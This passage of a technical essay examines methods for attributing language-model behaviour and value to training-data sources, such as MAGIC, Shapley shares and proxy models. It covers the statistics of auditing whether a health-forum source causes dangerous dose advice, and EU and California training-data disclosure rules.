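### Following an example to the end of the run

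MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, also studies one run, but it includes an example's effect on all later updates:

1. Give every training example a weight of 1, which multiplies its loss.
2. Train the model, saving enough intermediate states to reconstruct each update.
3. Start from the measured output and work backward through the updates, calculating how a small change in each example's weight would have changed that output.
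4. To predict the output without some of the examples, subtract their derivatives from the original output.

The unrolled differentiation described earlier runs forward and needs a separate vector for each removed example or group. MAGIC runs backward, so one pass covers every example, but only for one measured output. In practice, a pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. An auditor with 500 prompts could still use one pass by measuring their average loss, which is a single output. Separate results for each prompt would take 500 passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce this computation by handling many outputs together. The output must also change smoothly with the weights. A count of dangerous answers does not, so the auditor would have to measure something like the probability of a dangerous answer.

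The largest model Ilyas and Engstrom tested was Google's Gemma-2B, the two-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which they fine-tuned on instructions. On that model, existing methods did no better than random guessing. On CIFAR-10 images, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the retrained models' losses, compared with 0.25 for the best existing methods. Its predictions became less accurate as the share of training data removed rose from 1% to 20%. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to changes in the examples' weights, and many standard procedures don't. One remedy is to apply MAGIC only after a few hundred steps of normal training, but this leaves out the effect of the earliest data.

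MAGIC predicts the effect of a removal by adding up the effects of single examples. An owner's predicted contribution is therefore the same in every coalition, and the Shapley formula would return that same number. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) scales up influence functions in order to credit data providers, and these functions have the same limitation.

Ilyas and Engstrom hold the seed fixed, but they point out that averaging predictions over several seeds would answer the question about the training process. The spread across seeds would also measure how much an owner's effect varies, but they do not report it.

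### Combining models tuned on one source each

Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann (2025), in *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning*, reduced the number of training runs for nine sources from 511 to nine. Their method applies to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. In theory, training on a source until it has nothing more to teach multiplies the odds between any two answers by a factor that depends on the source and not on the starting model. Training on several sources in turn multiplies the odds by all their factors, in any order. The score of answer y under coalition S is therefore

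log π₀(y) + Σ ( log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over the sources in S, π₀(y) is the probability of the answer under the base model, and πᵢ(y) is its probability under a model tuned on source i alone. If the base model finds two answers equally likely, a model tuned on A prefers the first by 2 to 1, and a model tuned on B prefers it by 3 to 1, then the coalition of A and B prefers it by 6 to 1.

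This formula can exaggerate what a source adds when it overlaps with another. If B holds the same pairs as A, each single-source model gives odds of 2 to 1 for the first answer, and the formula gives 4 to 1 for the coalition. A developer who pooled the two copies and trained until the model stopped improving would get 2 to 1, because the second copy adds no new preferences. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that training on sources in turn need not match training on pooled data. In their test on a model with 135 million parameters, the two procedures ranked the answers differently in 1.3% of pairs with three sources and 3.0% with nine.

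They also checked the formula against models that they trained on three, six and nine sources. They used four base models, the largest being Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters. For 512 pairs of answers, they measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse answer. The formula's average error was at most twice the average difference between three training runs with different seeds. Whether this error is small depends on how much training changed the gaps. If a new seed changed them half as much as training did, an error twice the seed difference would be as large as the whole effect of training.

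To calculate the shares, Tamine and colleagues had the base model write 16 answers to each prompt. For each of the 512 coalitions, including the empty one, they chose the answer with the highest combined score and graded it with a reward model, a model trained to rate answers. They covered every coalition, so the shares had no error from sampling orderings. The shares were broadly similar under three reward models. In an earlier version with four sources, the Evol-Instruct source made answers more helpful but had the most negative share for harmlessness.

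The base model writes all the candidate answers, so the shares can miss a source's effect on answers that the base model rarely gives. If it gives a certain kind of dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 candidates has only a 1.6% chance of including one. A source that made such answers common would then seem harmless on almost every prompt.

The shares come from one data sample and one seed per source, and Tamine and colleagues reported no variance for them. The noise in a single training run may matter more here than when an analyst retrains every coalition, because one unlucky run affects all 256 coalitions that include its source. The shares estimate the value a training procedure would get from each source, and they don't describe a particular model that a company trained on the pooled data.

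### Small models in place of large ones

The approach that needs the least computation is to value the sources with a different model. Schoch, Mishra and Ji (2023), in *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values*, trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal representations of the texts and used the classifier's Shapley values to select data for the language model. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) replaces fine-tuning with kernel regression, which makes predictions from the similarities between examples. The analyst calculates all the similarities once and then uses only the relevant ones for each coalition. The paper also tests whether an example's score keeps its sign when the dataset is resampled. Leave-one-out scores often changed sign, while Shapley values were considerably more robust. This is one of the few direct tests of how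 the data draw affects attribution in language models, though it covers only single examples, and the sign of their scores rather than the variance.

In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed prices for training data that combine a measure of text quality with three estimates of a source's effect on a small model: leave-one-out, an influence function and a Shapley value from 64 random orderings. The model was a logistic regression on word counts, and each of three subject areas supplied 12 training examples divided among four sources. The resulting 12 sources form 4,095 non-empty coalitions, and the model was small enough that the researchers could have trained it on each coalition and calculated the Shapley values exactly.

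Xu and colleagues defined realised utility as the leave-one-out effect on the same small model they used for valuation. As they acknowledge, the average rank correlation of 0.986 between leave-one-out values and realised utility therefore shows only that the procedure gives consistent results. The Shapley values had a correlation of −0.042 with realised utility, but this isn't evidence against them, because leave-one-out and the Shapley value can rank owners differently even when both are exact.

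The influence scores had a correlation of −0.932 with the leave-one-out values, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the tiny sample and the difficulty of estimating curvature. A reversed sign is a more likely cause. Their formula gives the change in loss when an example receives more weight, so helpful examples have negative scores, while helpful sources have positive leave-one-out values. The two methods may therefore have agreed closely. If so, the influence score would raise the price of harmful sources, because the combined price adds it with a positive weight.

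Xu and colleagues also give each source a 95% interval based on the spread between the three estimates. They describe it as a heuristic, but it would still mislead a buyer because the estimates measure different things. In the first three-owner example, A's leave-one-out value is 6 and its Shapley value is 18. Both are exact, yet the formula gives an interval from about 0.2 to 23.8. The interval also doesn't show how a source's value would change with another data draw. The seed does not affect this kind of regression.

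Xu and colleagues estimate each source's value for a large model by multiplying its value for a small model by a factor that depends only on the two models' sizes. This assumes that the sources rank the same on both models. Tests on actual language models give that assumption some support. When Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 corpora, results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora was better for a one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025) found that changes in training data generally affect the predictions of small and large language models in similar ways.

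Knowing which of two corpora is better isn't enough to compute a Shapley share, which depends on the size of a source's effect in many coalitions. The overlap between sources may also change with scale, if a large model learns from one source what a small model could learn only from two. A small model also can't be used to assign credit for a behaviour it never shows. Shares computed with small models describe the large model's training process only to the extent that the small model's process resembles it.

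### The cost of measuring the variance

None of these valuations of language-model data included a contribution variance. Estimating one would require repeating the whole valuation with new samples from every source. The table shows how many training runs, or how much equivalent computation, this would take for nine sources and 20 data draws.

| Method | One valuation | 20 valuations |
|---|---|---|
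| In-Run Data Shapley, first-order | 1 | 20 |
| MAGIC, for one measured output | 3 to 5 | 60 to 100 |
| Combining models tuned on one source each | 9 | 180 |
| Retraining on every coalition | 511 | 10,220 |

The runs differ in length, since a model tuned on one source sees only part of the data. With twenty draws, the variance estimate would have a relative standard error of about 32% if the shares were normally distributed. Many laboratories can afford 180 short fine-tuning runs. Pretraining uses most of a model's training data, and even 20 full-scale runs would be far too expensive for a frontier model.

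Combining tuned models further reduces the number of training runs needed. With nine sources and five models per source, each tuned on its own sample with its own seed, an analyst would train 45 models and could form nearly two million sets containing one model from each source. As in the pooled method of Jia and Pei, however, using more sets would not remove the error from having only five models per source.

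How much the seed matters depends on what the analyst measures. For the 135-million-parameter model, Tamine and colleagues found that a new seed changed the gap between two answers' log-probabilities by an average of up to 0.60 after training on three sources and up to 0.90 after nine, which correspond to factors of about 1.8 and 2.5 in the odds. Such changes are large for a single pair of answers but may partly cancel in an average over many prompts. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Training generally progressed similarly across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. An analyst who trains only one model per source could not recognise an outlier.

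For average scores, seed noise need not prevent us from valuing whole sources, as the earlier estimate for ten owners suggested. The larger obstacle is having to train a model for every coalition.

### Royalties and other payments

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed the Shapley royalty share in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. When a model produces a picture or text, the utility of a coalition of copyright owners is the log-probability that a model trained only on their data would produce the same work. Each owner receives a fraction of the revenue equal to its Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' values. If there are two owners, with values of 6 and 2, they receive 75% and 25%.

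Dividing each owner's value by the total discards the size of the values. Values of 0.06 and 0.02 give the same percentages as values of 3 and 1, even though the smaller values mean the owners' data hardly affected the work. Someone must therefore decide separately how much money to distribute. Negative values can also produce shares above 100% or below zero. For example, values of 3, 1 and −2 give shares of 150%, 50% and −100%.

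When the data are drawn at random, an owner's average royalty can differ from its share of the total expected contribution. Suppose two owners have values of 6 and 2 in one draw and 1 and 3 in another, equally likely draw. The first owner has 58% of the total expected contribution, but its royalties of 75% and 25% average 50%. A contract should therefore state whether the market averages the values before or after converting them to royalty shares.

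Wang and colleagues used In-Run Data Shapley to argue that owners deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. They had GPT-4 rewrite training texts more and more freely, and ranked about 320,000 training texts by their value for each new version. When the new text shared only a topic with the original, the original still ranked about 142nd on average, compared with about 20,900th in a search based on shared words. This is good evidence that the method detects more than copying, but it doesn't show how much the owner should receive. The 142nd most valuable of 320,000 texts may still have a tiny share of the total value.

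Payments also affect who takes part. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, studied a buyer with a fixed budget and contributors who join only if the payment covers their private costs. They assumed that an additional contributor never lowers the total value and adds less when more have already joined. If the buyer divides the budget in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no stable outcome, meaning that in every possible group someone would gain by joining or leaving. A stable outcome always exists if each contributor instead receives

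budget × ( v(S) − v(S without i) ) / v(S),

provided that every contributor's cost is below the budget. The reason is short. Joining pays exactly when it raises the group's value multiplied by (1 − cost/budget) for every member. Each profitable decision to join or leave raises this quantity, so the changes must eventually stop. When each cost is a small part of the budget, the group that remains has at least about half the value of the best group the buyer could afford.

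In the first three-owner example, A and B have overlapping data. With a budget of 100, Shapley payments to A, B and C would be 39, 39 and 22, while this rule would pay 13, 13 and 22. If A and B each have costs of 20, one of them, say A, leaves. B then receives 75 and C receives 25, and A would still earn only 13 by returning. The buyer loses 6 points of accuracy but avoids paying twice for much the same material. This may be a sensible way to recruit contributors, but the payments no longer measure how much each owner's data shaped the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also treat the value of each group as known and fixed, whereas a developer would have to estimate it from noisy training runs.

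Some companies pay for documents when a model uses them to answer a question, as in Parallel's Index (2026). This differs from paying for training data. The players are the documents the system retrieved, and an analyst can measure a coalition's utility by having the same model answer again with only those documents. With five documents, this takes 32 answers and no training. The answers may vary between attempts, but repeating them takes little compute, so the analyst could also estimate the variance. Such payments don't compensate owners whose text the model learned from but did not retrieve. A publisher could be owed money for both training and retrieval, but a record of retrieved documents would provide evidence only for the retrieval claim.

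## Auditing a frontier model: what the test would require

A market can divide money using approximate shares, but to blame one source for a model's behaviour, an auditor needs a test that could also rule that source out. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on 20 sources, and the chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicines. The auditor suspects one source, an archive of a health forum.

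### Defining the question

The auditor should settle four definitions before seeing any results:

- The utility is the percentage of answers that recommend a dangerous dose. The prompts come at random from a stated bank of medical questions, and the same grading procedure judges every answer.
- The owners are the 20 sources, each defined by a list of documents.
- The process being repeated is everything the developer would do to train the model again. Here, each repetition draws new documents from every source, uses a new seed and includes the safety training that follows pretraining.
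- The null hypothesis is that the average rate, over data draws and seeds, is the same with and without the forum.

Removing the forum also requires a rule for what, if anything, replaces it. The developer can train on less text, which compares the forum with nothing, or fill the gap with more text from the other 19 sources, which compares the forum with their average. The second rule is closer to what a developer with a fixed compute budget would do, but a change in the rate could then come partly from the added text.

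If a general web crawl also contains the forum's pages, removing the archive leaves much of its text in the training set, and the test measures only what the archive adds to the copies in the crawl. To measure the effect of the forum's text, the developer would have to remove those copies too.

### How many runs a simple test takes

The simplest test is leave-one-out. The developer trains some models on all 20 sources and others without the forum, and the auditor compares the average rates. The number of runs needed in each of these two arms is approximately

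n = 2σ² × ( z(level) + z(power) )² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rate between runs in the same arm, and δ is the smallest change the auditor wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z(level) is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ, z(power) is 0.84. If σ is 2 percentage points and δ is 1 point, the formula gives 2 × 4 × 2.80² ≈ 63 runs per arm, or 126 in total.

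An auditor who tested all 20 sources at the 5% level could expect one false finding even if no source had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the auditor would test each source at 0.25%. This raises z(level) to 3.02 and the number of runs to 120 per arm. All the tests can share one set of models trained on the full data, so there are 21 arms and 2,520 runs. Enlarging the shared arm to about 330 runs and reducing each of the others to 73 gives the same power with about 1,790 runs.

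| Illustrative goal, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a change of 1 point in either direction, one source | 63 |
| Detect a rise of 1 point, ignoring any fall, one source | 50 |
| Detect a change of 1 point in either direction, 20 sources | 120 |
| Detect a change of 0.5 points in either direction, one source | 252 |
| Show that a source with no effect changes the rate by less than 1 point | 69 |

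These figures depend heavily on σ, which the auditor would have to estimate from a pilot. If σ were only 0.56 points, the upper figure *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* gives for average test scores, six or seven runs per arm would be enough to detect a 1-point change. But the rate of one specific behaviour could vary more than an average over many tests. A small pilot would also estimate σ imprecisely. With five runs and normally distributed rates, a 95% interval for σ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of σ.

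Scoring each run on more prompts may remove some of the variation. Suppose the rate is about 10% and the auditor scores each run on its own random set of 500 prompts. The choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers then contribute a standard deviation of 1.3 points, or 1.8 of the total variance of 4. Using 5,000 prompts would reduce that part to 0.18, and the auditor would need 38 runs per arm instead of 63. Generating 4,500 more answers per run takes far less computation than training another model.

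It could also help to match each model trained without the forum to one trained with it, using the same seed and the same documents from the other sources. If the rates of matched models have a correlation of 0.5, 32 pairs are enough. The correlation may be much lower, though, because removing a large source changes most of the batches.

### Separating data, seeds and orderings

Because leave-one-out can miss a harm that two sources share, an auditor who suspects such an overlap would estimate Shapley values instead. Suppose the auditor uses G data draws, R seeds for each draw and m random orderings for each seed, and keeps the seed the same for every coalition in a game. The forum's credit in one ordering is then

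μ + a(draw) + b(draw, seed) + e(draw, seed, ordering).

The first term, μ, is the forum's expected contribution. The second is the difference between μ and the forum's average share over seeds for that data draw. The third is the further difference due to the particular seed, and the last is the gap between the credit in one ordering and the exact share in that game. Each deviation averages zero when everything before it in the list is fixed, so the deviations are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The overall average includes G independent values of a, GR values of b and GRm values of e, so

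Var(estimated mean) = σ²(data)/G + σ²(seed)/(GR) + σ²(orderings)/(GRm).

More orderings reduce only the last term, and more seeds reduce only the last two. The next table shows four ways to divide 120 orderings, assuming variances of 4 for data, 9 for seeds and 36 for orderings. With 20 sources, each ordering takes up to 20 training runs, so every design needs up to 2,400 runs.

| Data draws (G) | Seeds per draw (R) | Orderings per seed (m) | Variance of the estimated mean | Standard error, in points |
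|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 1.55 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 120 | 13.3 | 3.65 |

With one draw and one seed, the auditor can observe only the spread between orderings and would report a standard error of √(36/120) = 0.55. That is lower than any figure in the table, although this design has the largest true error. The design with 120 draws gives the most precise mean, but it can't separate the three variances because every draw has only one seed and one ordering. Separating them takes at least two of each:

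1. For σ²(orderings), calculate the sample variance of the credits within each combination of draw and seed, and average the results.
2. For σ²(seed), average the credits for each seed, calculate the sample variance of these averages within each draw, and average over the draws. Then subtract σ²(orderings)/m.
3. For σ²(data), calculate the sample variance of the G draw averages. Then subtract σ²(seed)/R and σ²(orderings)/(Rm).

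This adds a level to the correction for ordering error described earlier, and the estimates can again be negative. The standard error of the mean needs no subtraction, because the sample variance of the draw averages, divided by G, already includes all three sources of variation.

With these figures, if the utility is the rate of one training run, the contribution has a variance of 4 + 9 = 13 and a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the utility is the expected rate over seeds, the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2 points.

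### One released model and many possible ones

One completed run gives a single rate. With 5,000 prompts and a rate of 10%, the auditor would know that model's rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, but not how much the rate varies between runs. The sample variance can't be computed from one run because its formula divides by the number of runs minus one. Checkpoints saved during the run can't replace new runs because they share the same data, starting weights and history. Methods that follow a single run, such as In-Run Data Shapley, have the same limitation.

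A source whose effect varies widely between training runs may still have determined how the released model behaves. Suppose the forum raises the rate of dangerous answers by 30 points in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others. Its mean effect is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 9. By the criterion of Nguyen and colleagues, this influence is too noisy to trust because its standard deviation exceeds its average absolute size. The criterion is sensible for predicting the next run, but if the released model came from the one run in ten, the forum is responsible for most of its dangerous answers.

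The auditor could estimate the probability that the forum caused the released model's high rate by comparing how often high rates occur in runs with and without the forum. Suppose that 10% of runs with the forum have a high rate, compared with 2% of runs without it. If the forum never prevents a high rate that would otherwise have occurred, it caused the high rate in (10 − 2)/10 = 80% of the runs that had both the forum and a high rate. The probability for the released model is also 80%, unless the auditor has other evidence about its training run.

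A source can also change the spread without changing the mean, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed for single examples. If the rate is always 5% without the forum, but is 0% in half the runs with it and 10% in the other half, the averages are the same, so the auditor should compare the variances too. For normally distributed rates, 63 runs per arm give about 80% power to detect a doubling of the variance.

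A wide interval is not evidence that a source had no influence. With five runs per arm, a standard deviation of 2 points and an observed rise of 1 point, the 95% interval extends from −1.9 to 3.9 points, which includes both zero and a rise of 3 points. A test this small would detect a true rise of 1 point only about one time in ten. To conclude that the forum's effect is negligible, the auditor would have to choose the largest change that counts as negligible and show that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero. If the margin is 1 point and the forum has no effect, 69 runs per arm give an 80% chance that a 90% interval fits inside it. The 90% interval is the usual choice because it corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

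### Are variance-aware audits worth the computation?

The best reason to measure the variance is that an auditor who doesn't will often make false accusations. If the auditor trained just one model with the forum and one without, the difference between their rates would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Even if the forum had no effect, it would have a 36% chance of appearing to raise the rate by at least 1 point.

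Developers will not train a frontier model from scratch 126 times for an audit. If the suspect source enters only during fine-tuning, the developer can start every run from the same pretrained checkpoint, which makes the test affordable. For pretraining data, the developer could use smaller proxy models, but only if they show the behaviour too. If they don't, the audit should report that the effect is undetermined and state the smallest effect that the completed runs could detect.

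Answering a complaint from people harmed by the released model requires comparing that model with one trained without the forum's data, even if they object that other possible models are irrelevant. Using the same seed for both is only a convention, and several runs with different seeds would show whether the conclusion depends on the seed.

Developers could also exploit the variance by doing only a few runs and presenting the wide interval as evidence that the forum's contribution is negligible. The auditor can prevent this by fixing in advance the number of runs and the threshold for a negligible contribution, and by reporting an inconclusive test as inconclusive. A regulator might still reasonably require the developer to drop the forum on weak evidence if the forum is easy to replace and the possible harm is serious.

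The most serious objection is that an interval covers only the randomness included in the design. A different grading procedure, list of sources or rule for replacing removed text could change the result by more than the width of the interval. More runs would not help, so the auditor should publish these choices and repeat the analysis under a few reasonable alternatives. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) describes a related problem in safety evaluations, where developers decide what counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

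### What developers have to disclose in the EU

The test also requires information that developers rarely publish. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. This rule took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

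The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies list fewer domains. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and for text they report only whether the total is under 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Maynard points out that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion parameters all fall into the top band.

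Developers were slow to comply. In late 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro described its training data in broad categories, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised major providers for not meeting even the template's reduced standard. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search ending on 12 January 2026 found only five summaries, none from the major providers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

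By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had counted 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. It grades the summaries for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which train open models, received some of the highest grades. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+.

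An auditor could not tell from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) whether the health forum was in the training data, let alone remove it. OpenAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text and named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It described the most relevant crawled domains only by category, such as "legal and government resources". In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found that no provider named the specific websites it crawled, and that most providers that used Common Crawl didn't state which version.

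According to the summary, OpenAI generated some of the training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This complicates any removal test, because if the forum had helped train one of those models, it could have influenced GPT-6 Astra even if OpenAI had left it out of the new training set. Measuring this indirect effect would require retraining the older model without the forum and regenerating its synthetic data.

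### What regulators and courts can obtain

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can obtain more information than the public can. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

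Access to a finished model lets the AI Office measure the rate of a behaviour, but not how that rate would change without a given data source. The European Commission states that the office will supervise the summaries of training data without checking whether a provider used specific content.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). A summary may give an artist a dataset and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

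xAI is challenging the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that this decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

Lawsuits can force developers to disclose more, but the disclosures may be incomplete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reported that the judge called it "rather fanciful" to think Meta had used only nine.

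Neither the EU template nor California's law requires developers to provide attribution results. People with access to a model and its data can carry out attribution at large scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite research that applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters. That research examined how the models generalise, whereas an audit of the health forum would need a stated null hypothesis and an estimate of the variation between runs.

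### Provenance records as evidence

A provenance record lists each training document, its source, the filters the developer applied to it and when in training it was used. Keeping the record takes little computation, and variation between training runs doesn't affect it because it describes the released model's own run. A complete record that doesn't include the forum's text rules out direct influence more clearly than any attribution method can, though the forum could still have influenced the model indirectly, for example through synthetic data.

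However, the presence of the forum's text doesn't show what effect it had. An archive full of dangerous doses might lower the rate of dangerous answers if experienced forum members usually correct the doses. The amount of text doesn't reliably indicate its effect either, since a small source may be the only one that covers a topic.

Provenance is most persuasive when it links a specific output to a source. Suppose the chatbot repeatedly recommends the same unusual wrong dose, and a search of the training data finds that dose only in the forum. This would be strong evidence that those answers came from the forum, even without retraining. If ten sources contain the dose, the search doesn't show how much each contributed. Attribution could help estimate that, but it also depends on provenance, because removing a source requires knowing which documents and copies belong to it.

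The developer writes the record, so an auditor needs a way to check it. If the developer deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of the record with a third party during training, the auditor can detect later changes, but not documents missing from the start. To look for omissions, the auditor could choose a few stretches of training at random and have the developer repeat each one from a saved checkpoint, using only the recorded batches. If the resulting weights differ from the next saved checkpoint by more than ordinary hardware noise, the record is wrong or incomplete. This check repeats only a small part of one training run, so it would be practical even for a frontier model if the developer saved the checkpoints, seeds and batch order.
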